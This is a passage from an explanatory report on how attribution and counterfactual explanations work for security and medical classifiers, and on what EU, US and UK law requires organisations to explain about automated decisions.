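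so a large transfer counts only after a login from a new address. Scores above 0.5 raise an alert. If jsmith has never used this address, then F = 2, N = 1 and T = 1, and the score is 0.95. With an ordinary login as the baseline (all three features 0), the score is 0.05. Shapley values divide the difference of 0.9 as follows:

| Feature | Attribution | Where the analyst can check it |
|---|---|---|
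| New address | 0.5 | Entry at 14:06:15 and jsmith's earlier logins |
| Large transfer | 0.3 | Entry at 14:08:10 |
| Two failed logins | 0.1 | Entries at 14:05:31 and 14:05:45 |

Because of the top feature, the analyst checks jsmith's login history, which is not in the log above. Suppose the staff calendar shows that jsmith is at a conference, and the address belongs to the conference hotel. As with the login alarm, the attribution does not give the effect of removing the feature. If the detector had treated the address as known, the score would have been 0.15, because the transfer would not have counted either. An analyst who simply subtracted the feature's 0.5 from the original score would get 0.45, which is still close to the threshold.

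The second feature is a large transfer. The log shows that the data came in, from an outside address to the company's machine, even though a large transfer suggests that someone is stealing data. Perhaps jsmith uploaded a presentation, or an intruder uploaded tools for an attack. The detector's feature records the size of the transfer but not its direction, so no attribution method could reveal that the data came in.

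The analyst therefore checks the files that arrived on 10.0.0.72 and phones jsmith. If jsmith made the login and the files are harmless, the analyst can close the alert and record both facts as the reason. If jsmith knows nothing about the login, the analyst has grounds to block the account and isolate the machine. The ranked list helped the analyst decide where to look first, but the justification for either decision comes from the log, the files and the phone call.

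### Early comparisons of methods

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, developed an attribution method specifically for security classifiers. They argued that a few wrongly highlighted pixels at the edge of an object do little harm, while one wrongly highlighted byte of code can seriously mislead an analyst. Like LIME, LEMNA hides random features and fits a simple model to the results. Instead of one linear model, however, it fits several and uses the one that best approximates the classifier near the input. It also limits how much the weights β of neighbouring features can differ:

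Σ |βⱼ − βⱼ₋₁| ≤ S.

A small S gives neighbouring bytes similar weights, so the explanation tends to highlight whole instructions. A large S, which effectively removes the limit, suits features in no particular order.

Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on networks that find where functions begin in machine code and on a classifier that detects malicious PDF files. For the function finders, LEMNA's typical error in approximating the network's output was 0.010 to 0.020, compared with 0.153 to 0.178 for LIME. Hiding the five bytes, out of 200, that LEMNA ranked highest changed at least 75% of the classifications. On the PDF classifier, LIME's choice of features was no better than random.

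Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, reached a different conclusion about LEMNA. They compared six methods on four security classifiers, including another version of the PDF classifier. These are the averages:

| Method | Score left as top features are removed (low is good) | Sparsity (high is good) | Overlap of top features between runs | Time per explanation |
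|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 s |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 s |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 s |
| Plain gradient | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1 | 0.005 s |
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1 | 0.3 s |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1 | 0.05 s |

Sparsity measures how many features receive attributions close to zero. It matters because an analyst can examine only a few features. For one malicious Android app, relevance propagation gave substantial attributions to 14 features, while LEMNA gave them to 2,048.

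In the deletion test (the first column of numbers), LEMNA did worse than LIME on all four classifiers, including the PDF classifier. Each group wrote its own version of the software and used different settings, so it is hard to say which result is right. The deletion test is also weak because, as described earlier, the classifier may react to unrealistic inputs.

Another criterion was whether a method always produces a usable explanation. LIME, LEMNA and SHAP had trouble with harmless files, because they learn from changes in the predicted class when parts of a file are hidden, and hiding parts of a harmless file seldom makes it look malicious. A usable result requires at least about 5% of a file's altered copies to change class, and in one collection of Android apps, only 31% of the harmless apps reached 5%. An analyst asking why the detector let an app through could get an explanation that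 scores every feature as zero.

Warnecke and colleagues recommended integrated gradients and relevance propagation, which need access to the network's internals. For customers without this access, they tried training a copy on the network's outputs and explaining the copy instead. This was a rough substitute at best, since the copy's top ten features matched about seven of the original's for an Android classifier and between five and six for the PDF classifier.

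### Detectors that learned their datasets

Warnecke and colleagues also examined what the attributions highlighted, and the results for one Android classifier were encouraging. For malware from the GoldDream family, the top features always formed the same sequence of instructions. The researchers traced this sequence to code that intercepts text messages and phone calls, which is the kind of explanation an analyst could use.

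The PDF classifier relied heavily on JavaScript, which appeared in 88% of the malicious files and 6% of the harmless ones. JavaScript is a sensible warning sign, but a detector that depends on it this much may miss malicious files that contain none. The classifier also used the number of US-letter-sized boxes, which has no obvious connection to security. A second Android classifier treated a combination of three ordinary features, including use of the touchscreen and permission to access the internet, as a sign that an app was harmless.

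Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) investigated such artefacts more thoroughly in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. One of their cases was VulDeePecker, a network for finding vulnerabilities in source code. They first read some of the data and noticed that certain buffer sizes (the amount of memory a program reserves) occurred almost only in one class. For example, 115 of the 116 buffers of size 32 were in code without a vulnerability.

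They then used relevance propagation to find the ten most important tokens in each piece of code. A placeholder for a number, which often stood for a buffer size, was among the top ten in 70.8% of cases, and an opening bracket in 61.1%. Brackets appear in all code, so they are unlikely to indicate a vulnerability. The group concluded that the network relied on combinations of artefacts, but found the attributions hard to interpret.

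A simpler model supported this conclusion. It used only runs of three tokens, yet it found 96.3% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for VulDeePecker at the same false-alarm rate. This shows that a program can do well on this dataset without following the code's logic, although it does not prove how VulDeePecker works. VulDeePecker also received only 50 tokens at a time, with the actual numbers removed, so it often could not have had enough information to tell whether the data fitted into the buffer, which determines whether there is a vulnerability.

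Arp and colleagues found similar problems in three other areas without using attribution methods:

- In Android malware detection, most harmless apps came from Google's store and many malicious ones from Chinese stores. The weights of a linear classifier showed that the address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app. When all the apps came from Google's store, the share of malware it detected fell from 96.4% to 84.6%.
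- In identifying programmers by their style, two classifiers relied on unused code that programmers copied from one file to the next. Deleting it from the test files reduced accuracy by 48%.
- In intrusion detection, a rule that only counted packets found 99.6% of the attack traffic in one recording. A complex neural network found 88.2% at the same false-alarm rate, so the recording was too easy to justify the network.

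As with the X-ray classifiers, attributions were one of several ways to find a shortcut, and often not the simplest. Arp and colleagues still recommend them. They reviewed 30 security papers and often could not tell whether a classifier had learned an artefact, because the researchers had not tried to explain its outputs.

Someone also has to decide which features are artefacts. In *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026), an expert examines each important feature of a malware classifier and labels it as either behaviour-related or an artefact. The researchers repeat this with different mixtures of training data to see whether the same problems recur.

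Developers can use such findings to improve a classifier. Guo and colleagues identified the features behind each error of their PDF classifier, made new training examples with random values for those features, and retrained the classifier on them. On 3,000 test files, missed malicious files fell from 28 to 10 and false alarms from 13 to 5. But they appear to have made the new examples from the test files the classifier had misclassified, so the improvement on other files may be smaller.

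### Do explanations help analysts?

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 security professionals and interviewed 24 analysts. The analysts rarely mentioned using graphs of feature contributions when handling live alerts. They wanted a short summary, evidence such as a known malicious address, and a recommended next step. One said, "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations." They also wanted context that a detector often lacks, such as how important a machine is to the company or what a user normally does.

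Analysts in the study were willing to accept output from a less accurate system if the explanation seemed relevant and cited evidence. This is a reason for caution, because an explanation can seem relevant without being faithful. The study recorded the analysts' opinions but did not measure whether explanations improved their decisions.

Ndichu and colleagues identify similar obstacles in their survey of research on alert screening. Explanations often don't fit into analysts' existing tools, don't correspond to security concepts, and take time to compute during an investigation. Ndichu and colleagues consider counterfactual explanations particularly suitable because they suggest what to investigate. An example for the alert above is "The score would have been 0.15 if jsmith had used this address before." This directs the analyst to the address and avoids the mistake of subtracting 0.5.

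An experiment by Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, measured both accuracy and speed. Twelve security analysts and twelve students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation:

| Explanation | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 s |
| Counterfactuals | 78% | 21.2 s |
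| Confidence display with optional written reasons | 82% | 19.1 s |

The style of explanation made a difference. Counterfactuals took the most time and effort, and less experienced participants sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically. But nobody judged alerts without an explanation, so the experiment does not show whether explanations are better than none. It also did not include attributions. Rajhans works for a security company, so an independent study with real alerts would be more convincing.

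*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (2026) did use SHAP in an intrusion detection system, but relied on self-reports from 15 participants. It recommends that future studies measure participants' behaviour. None of these studies shows that attributions make professional analysts faster or more accurate.

Analysts may have a greater need for help collecting evidence. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers worked inside a security operations centre and saw analysts repeatedly gather information from several systems for each alert. The researchers built an AI assistant that collects the evidence and drafts a report but leaves the decision to the analyst. For the alert above, it could fetch jsmith's login history and list the files that arrived on the machine. Moosmann and colleagues found that analysts often reached the right verdict without giving the right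 cause, and such a record might help with that too.

### How much to disclose

Explanations can also help attackers by revealing what a detector relies on. Guo and colleagues argue that this risk should not stop people from developing them, since tools for finding software faults carry the same risk and have still made software safer. However, the risk does justify giving different people different amounts of detail. A company can show full attributions to its own analysts and to an auditor bound by confidentiality, and the law makes some exceptions for security and policing. If the company locks jsmith's account, it can tell jsmith that the reason was a login from an unfamiliar address at 14:06. An intruder would already know about that login, and an innocent user needs the information to challenge the decision.

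### Bags, video and faces

Baggage scanners produce X-ray images, so a heatmap works much as it does in medicine. The main difference is that an officer can soon check whether the classifier was right by opening the bag. A misleading heatmap does little harm if the officer searches the whole bag, but it could be dangerous if they check only the highlighted area.

A video surveillance classifier might report a fight. A heatmap of one frame can show which people affected the score, but not the sequence of movements that looked like a fight. A guard deciding whether to intervene should watch the clip, which may show two friends playing.

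A face match is harder to check because an officer may have little more than two pictures. The software scores how similar two faces are and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) distinguishes two tasks. Verification compares two images, such as a traveller's face and a passport photo, and the explanation should include a heatmap for each. Identification compares one image with a gallery, and the explanation should show which pixels in the most similar gallery images resemble the face being identified.

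These heatmaps can be hard to read. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) presents a network that calculates the similarity of two faces by comparing small patches, so the heatmap follows more directly from the calculation. When two photographs showed the same person from different angles, as few as 20% of the patches were most similar to the patch in the same position in the other photograph. An officer who sees a highlighted patch near the eye therefore cannot assume that the network compared it with the eye in the other photograph.

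A heatmap can give an officer a reason to reject a match, for example if the similarity depends mainly on a cap or the background. It cannot show how many other people would have matched just as well. If the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000, and police search a gallery of five million people that does not include the offender, they should expect about 50 false matches. The heatmaps for all 50 might highlight the eyes and nose, and each could faithfully show a real similarity.

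In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Michigan State Police had run a poor-quality still from the shop's security video through face recognition software, which returned Williams's driving licence photo. A security contractor then picked him out of a set of photographs, but she had seen the thief only in the same video. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

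A heatmap could have shown which parts of the two faces raised the similarity score, but it would not have shown that Williams was the wrong man. To judge the match, a court would need to know how good the image was, who else the search returned and with what scores, and whether anything else placed Williams in the shop. Good records can provide the first two, but the third requires further investigation. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest anyone solely because of a face recognition result, or because of a photo line-up based on such a result without independent evidence.

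## What does European law require to be explained?

European Union law contains no general duty to explain what a classifier computed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights when organisations make automated decisions about them. The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It mostly regulates the companies that make AI systems and the organisations that use them, but its Article 86 also gives affected people a right to an explanation. Further rules cover medical devices and police work. A patient, an employee locked out of an account and a suspect picked out by face recognition may therefore have quite different rights.

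### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR's duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A hospital is normally the controller of its patients' data, and an employer is normally the controller of its staff's login records. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Controllers may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Controllers that rely on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

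Health data, and biometric data used to identify a person, have stronger protection. A controller may base a solely automated decision on them only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and needs suitable safeguards in both cases. A hospital that let software decide on its own which patients get a scan would have to meet these conditions before any duty to explain became relevant.

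Three articles require the controller to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and they differ mainly in timing. Under Article 13, a controller that collects data from the person must provide the information at that point. Under Article 14, a controller that obtains the data elsewhere usually has up to a month. Article 15 lets people request the information themselves, including after a decision, and the controller normally has a month to reply. Information under the first two articles is necessarily general because no decision has been made yet, so only Article 15 can produce an explanation of a particular outcome.

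All three articles guarantee this information only for the automated decisions that Article 22 covers. If a radiologist reads an X-ray herself and also consults a classifier, the decision is hers and Article 22 does not cover it. Her patient can obtain a copy of the personal data, which should include the classifier's score, but has no clear right under the GDPR to learn how the software produced it. Whether Article 22 applies also depends on how significantly the decision affects the person. A login alarm that requires a second password hardly affects anyone significantly, while one that automatically suspends an employee without pay almost certainly does.

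### When a score is already a decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against the German credit agency SCHUFA in case C-634/21. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The case concerned a woman who had been refused a loan and asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued, as other suppliers of scores had, that its customers made the decisions.

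Without the ruling, SCHUFA could have refused to give an explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how the score was produced. In the case before the Court, the lender refused almost every applicant with a low score, so having a bank employee at the end of the process made little difference.

The Court ruled on credit scoring, but its reasoning could extend to other scores. If nurses follow a triage program's ranking in nearly every case, a patient could argue that the ranking is the decision. Courts have not settled how often staff must depart from a score before they count as deciding for themselves. The reasoning is also harder to apply to suppliers that are not controllers. SCHUFA held its own data and was a controller, but a software company that processes patients' data only on a hospital's instructions is not. The patient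 would then have to seek an explanation from the hospital, which may know little about the model.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

SCHUFA left open what an explanation must contain. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified as CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had rated her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, citing trade secrets, and lost in 2019.

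CK still got no further information. The agency had told her that certain social and demographic data had counted equally towards her score, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, considered this enough. What she had received also appeared to be wrong, since it showed very good credit standing although the operator had refused her as a bad risk. A Viennese court then appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose:

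- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check whether the explanation was true. The Viennese court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

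The Court held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation. Lawyers had disputed whether the GDPR contained one, because the word "explanation" appears in a recital (an introductory passage that guides interpretation but is not binding) and not in Article 22. The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. The controller must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that the person can understand which data the controller used. The controller must do this even when the calculation is complex.

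Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court did not forbid a controller to disclose a formula alongside a proper explanation. It also suggested that, for profiling of this kind, it might be enough for the controller to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

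Suppose an agency gives every customer 30 points, plus 4 for each year at their current address and half a point for each year of age, and customers need 60 to pass. A 40-year-old whose record shows one year at her address gets 30 + 4 + 20 = 54. The agency could tell her that she would have passed after two and a half years at the address. If she has lived there for three years, she knows that the agency has the wrong date and that her score should be 62. With hundreds of inputs instead of two, the formula would be of little use to her, but the statement about her address would be just as clear.

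She would also have passed if she had been 52. The Court did not specify which of several possible changes a controller must mention, and an agency might prefer not to draw attention to age. But the agency must still make clear which of her data it used, so it could not leave age out. The Court left it to the Viennese court to judge whether explaining how different data would have changed the result would be enough in CK's case, so the judgment permits this form of explanation but does not require it.

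The words "actually applied" matter because the information given to CK seemed to contradict the real assessment. If the two differed, the agency has to explain the procedure behind the assessment that led to the refusal. An easily understood explanation of a different calculation would not comply, so whether attributions qualify depends on how faithfully they describe the classifier's calculation.

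### Who gets to see a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that access would reveal a company's trade secrets. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. Companies' secrets and other people's personal data deserve protection, but protecting them must not mean withholding all information.

Under the procedure the Court laid down, a controller that considers part of an explanation secret must give that part to the data protection authority or the court handling the case. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. It can order disclosure of all, part or none of the disputed material, but no more than the person's right to an effective legal remedy requires.

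This partly meets the expert's concern about checking. CK may never see other customers' scores, but an authority can demand all the information it needs, and its staff are bound by professional secrecy. If it has the necessary expertise, it could therefore test whether the explanation matches the real calculation. However, the process can be slow for the person affected. CK's dispute began before October 2019, and more than five years later the Court of Justice was still clarifying the law for the Viennese court, which still had to decide the case.

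### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act's relevant duties apply to high-risk systems, of which there are two kinds. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under certain EU product laws if that product needs an outside safety assessment. This includes most diagnostic software. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote face recognition, credit scoring and emergency triage. A listed system does not count as high-risk if its provider can show that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. However, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

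Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the general logic of the algorithms, the main design choices and their rationale, the training data, and the test results. The provider must also assess which technical measures will help users interpret the outputs. Smaller companies may submit a simplified version. The documentation is for authorities and outside assessors, and Article 11 gives patients and suspects no right to see it.

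For traceability, Article 12 requires that the system be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it worked. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, such as a search for a face in a police gallery, the logs must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The logs need not include the other candidates the search returned or their scores, which a court would also need.

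Under Article 13, the system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state its accuracy, its known limitations and the circumstances in which it may be dangerous. "Where applicable", they must also describe any technical ability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output, so the article does not oblige every provider to build in an explanation tool. The information goes to the deployer, such as a hospital or police force, and not to the person whom the output concerns.

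Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people who supervise it can understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article mentions available interpretation tools as one aid but doesn't name any. The deployer must assign supervision to people with suitable competence and authority. Under Article 26, deployers of Annex III systems that help make decisions about people must also tell those people that the system is being used, which they need to know before they can ask for an explanation.

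### Whom Article 86 covers

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act gave affected people no individual rights, as AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) recounts. Article 86 came later, and the European consumer organisation BEUC had campaigned for it. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation from the deployer if four conditions are met:

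- The deployer took the decision on the basis of a high-risk system's output.
- Annex III lists the system, in a point other than point 2, which covers critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects or similarly significant effects on the person.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human took part. That is its main contribution, since doctors, officers and officials usually make the final decision. It is less clear how large a part the system must have played. The article requires only that the deployer based the decision on the system's output, while recital 171 refers to decisions based mainly on it.

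The link to Annex III excludes many of the systems in medicine and security:

| System | Why it is or is not high-risk | Articles 11 to 14 apply from | Covered by Article 86? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia classifier for X-rays | Medical device | 2 August 2028 | No |
| Triage of emergency patients | Annex III, point 5 | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Malware detector or login alarm | Not listed | No date | No |
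| Software that monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour | Annex III, point 4 | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Safety component of an electricity supply | Annex III, point 2 | 2 December 2027 | No |
| Police search for a face in a gallery | Annex III, point 1 | 2 December 2027 | Yes, with exceptions |
| Check that a traveller matches a passport photo | Not listed | No date | No |

The table assumes that each system is used only for its stated purpose. According to the recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components of critical infrastructure, so a malware detector is not high-risk merely because it runs at a power station. A login alarm could be high-risk, however, if a company used it to assess whether employees were reliable, because it would then be evaluating their behaviour at work.

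Triage software can also be a medical device, which puts it in both categories of high-risk system. The 2026 amendments require providers of such software to follow the assessment procedure for medical devices. They do not remove the software from Annex III, so Article 86 should still cover it.

Suppose a triage program puts a patient with chest pain in the lowest category and a nurse confirms it. The hospital would have to say that the program proposed the category and the nurse reviewed it, and give the main grounds, such as normal blood pressure and a normal heart trace. It is uncertain whether "the main elements of the decision" include the reasons for the program's own output. If not, the hospital could comply by giving the nurse's reasons, even if she had mostly relied on a score she could not explain. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that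 the information must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. Recital 171 supports this reading, since it describes the explanation as a basis for exercising one's rights.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A bank customer rejected automatically by software would therefore rely on Article 15 of the GDPR and the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment. If a bank employee had genuinely weighed the score along with other evidence, the customer would rely on Article 86 instead.

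### Does Article 86 apply yet?

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), widely known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the AI Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and the duties in Articles 11 to 14 and 26, now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to products. The Omnibus did not change the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.

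The European Commission's *Article 86* shows that the article belongs to Chapter IX, on monitoring and remedies, which the Omnibus did not postpone. The right has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026. Its practical effect before December 2027 is doubtful for two reasons.

The first reason is that Article 86 concerns a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but Article 6, which makes the listed systems high-risk, has been postponed. Someone seeking an explanation could reply that Annex III identifies the systems clearly enough by itself. They could add that lawmakers who postponed so much else would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to, and that a hospital needs no technical standard to state the main grounds for a decision.

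The second reason is harder to answer. Under Article 111(2), as amended, "this Regulation" applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already in use before the starting date only if the design changes significantly from that date onwards. Every Annex III system in use today predates the December 2027 starting date, so on a literal reading no deployer yet owes anyone an explanation under Article 86.

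The same provision will weaken the right after December 2027. A system remains exempt as long as its design stays the same, and recital 39 of the Omnibus extends the exemption to later copies of the same type and model. So a private clinic could install a triage program in 2029 and owe its patients no explanation under Article 86, because another clinic had used the same program in 2027. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

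Three lawyers' guides to the amended Act do not settle the matter, and none mentions Article 86. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) treats 2 August 2026 as the starting date for everything the Omnibus did not postpone, which would include Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the classification rules among the postponed provisions, which supports the first objection. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) describes the exemption for existing systems as one from "the high-risk obligations". If that means only the duties in Chapter III, Article 86 could apply to existing systems after all.

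The literal reading of Article 111(2) seems stronger, since the article refers to the whole regulation and not to a single chapter. But the question is open until a court decides it, and a deployer that refuses every request now is taking a risk. A&O Shearman notes that consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions under the AI Act since 27 July 2026. For now, the GDPR gives people a much firmer basis to demand an explanation, at least if the decision was automated.

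The GDPR may change as well. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate bill that would reword Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which controllers may make them. A controller could then rely on a contract to justify an automated decision even if a human could have made the same decision. The conditions would stay largely the same, as would the right to contest a decision. The July 2026 regulation did not enact this proposal and expressly leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from some rules on the use of sensitive data.

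### Diagnostic software as a medical device

Software that provides information for diagnosis is generally a medical device under Regulation (EU) 2017/745. It is normally in class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. For class IIa and above, an outside assessor called a notified body has to check the device or the manufacturer's quality system before the device goes on sale.

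The manufacturer must show through a clinical evaluation that the device is safe and performs as intended. For software, it must also ensure that results are repeatable and reliable. It must give users instructions that cover performance, limitations and remaining risks, and keep monitoring the device once it is on the market. These duties mostly concern evidence that the device works, and they give patients no right to an explanation of an individual output.

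In August 2028, the AI Act will add duties on documentation, logs, instructions and oversight. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) confirms that medical devices remain subject to them, whereas the Omnibus moved machinery to a separate regime. But the new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit some of these duties, including those in Articles 11 to 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027, so manufacturers do not yet know exactly what they will have to provide.

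The GDPR and the AI Act give a patient whose radiologist used a pneumonia classifier few rights to an explanation. The radiologist made the decision, so it normally falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, and the classifier is not listed in Annex III of the AI Act. The patient can obtain the score as personal data and can ask the radiologist for her reasons under national rules on informing patients. The AI Act requires the manufacturer to help the hospital interpret how the classifier arrived at its score, but only from 2028.

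### Police and national security

When police forces process data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, Directive (EU) 2016/680 applies instead of the GDPR, through each country's legislation. It prohibits solely automated decisions that have adverse legal effects or significantly affect a person, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. The directive mentions a right to an explanation only in a recital.

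Access is also narrower than under the GDPR. People can ask which data the police hold about them and why, but the information they are entitled to does not include the logic of an automated decision. National law may restrict even this access to avoid obstructing an investigation or to protect public security. In that case, a person can ask the data protection authority to check the processing on their behalf, though they may learn little more than that the check has taken place. The GDPR applies in full to a shop that uses face recognition to look for known thieves, because the shop is not a police force.

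From December 2027, the AI Act will bar police from taking any decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a face recognition search of recorded footage for a suspect. Such a search needs authorisation from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court, except when police are first identifying a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national lawmakers may waive this check for law enforcement, migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

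If Robert Williams had been arrested in Europe under these rules, the police would have needed more than the match to justify the arrest. In principle, he could also have asked for an explanation under Article 86, because Annex III lists remote biometric identification. However, Article 86 allows exceptions under EU or national law, and several are likely to apply to police forces. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security.

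These exceptions do not remove the right to a fair hearing. In its 2022 judgment in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), on how countries screen airline passengers' data for links to terrorism and serious crime, the Court of Justice ruled out machine-learning systems that can change their own screening criteria without human review. One of its reasons was that passengers may be unable to challenge a result effectively if nobody can understand why the program flagged them.

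The Court also held that, before a passenger goes to court, the authorities need not disclose the exact criteria, but the passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to sue. Once the case is in court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program applied them. The passenger must be able to do so too, unless this would threaten state security. The judgment concerns one system for one kind of data, but it suggests that police who cannot explain a match to a judge may be unable to defend a decision based on it.

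## What do United States and United Kingdom law require?

United States law gives people no general right to an explanation of an automated decision. Congress and the states have instead passed laws for particular fields, so a lender that rejects a loan applicant must give specific reasons, but a hospital usually does not have to tell a patient what a classifier computed. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament rewrote the part on automated decisions in 2025.

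### Diagnostic software in the United States

Most diagnostic software is a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses whether it is safe and effective. The binding rules depend on the type of device. For software that characterises lesions suspected of being cancer, federal regulations require the manufacturer to describe the image-analysis algorithm to the FDA and to test whether the software improves the performance of people reading the images. The regulations do not require an explanation of each output.

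Adding a heatmap can change a product's legal category. The FDA has a category for triage software, which moves urgent scans up a radiologist's queue and, by definition, does not mark or highlight any location in the original image. A supplier that overlaid a heatmap on the scan would be selling a different kind of device and would have to provide different evidence.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices encourages manufacturers to supply clear labelling that explains what the AI does and its limits, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). This information describes the device in general. Principles that the FDA issued with its British and Canadian counterparts in 2024 mention the model's logic, but only "when available". The agency still planned to finalise the guidance in spring 2026, as MedTech Dive reported,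 but even final guidance would not bind manufacturers.

### When a clinician can check the basis of a recommendation

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 comes closer to the idea of an explanation. Software falls outside the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic instrument.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
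- It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to them.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, instead of relying primarily on them.

The last condition is part of an exemption, so suppliers don't have to meet it. If software cannot show the basis for its advice, its supplier may still sell it as a medical device by meeting the FDA's device rules. Lawyers call the exempt software "non-device" decision support and the rest "device" decision support, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains.

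An X-ray classifier fails the condition on images, however good its explanations are. The Act does not give a reason for treating images differently, but a sensible one is that a doctor has less to check the program's output against. If a program warns against a drug because the patient's potassium is too high, the doctor can look up the potassium level and the guideline. A report of pneumonia is based on the program's own interpretation of the pixels, so the doctor can only interpret the image again.

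In January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that the old version imposed limits that were not in the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA issued the new guidance without seeking public comment. They also note that the guidance never specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as promoting AI innovation.

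To allow independent review, the FDA recommends that the supplier state the software's intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the algorithm was developed and validated (Frier Levitt summarises the list). The software should also show relevant information about the individual patient, including what is unknown. A supplier could provide all of this without dividing a score among the input features. The FDA also considers how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it, because a doctor with two minutes to act may not have time to check the software's output.

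### Model cards in health records

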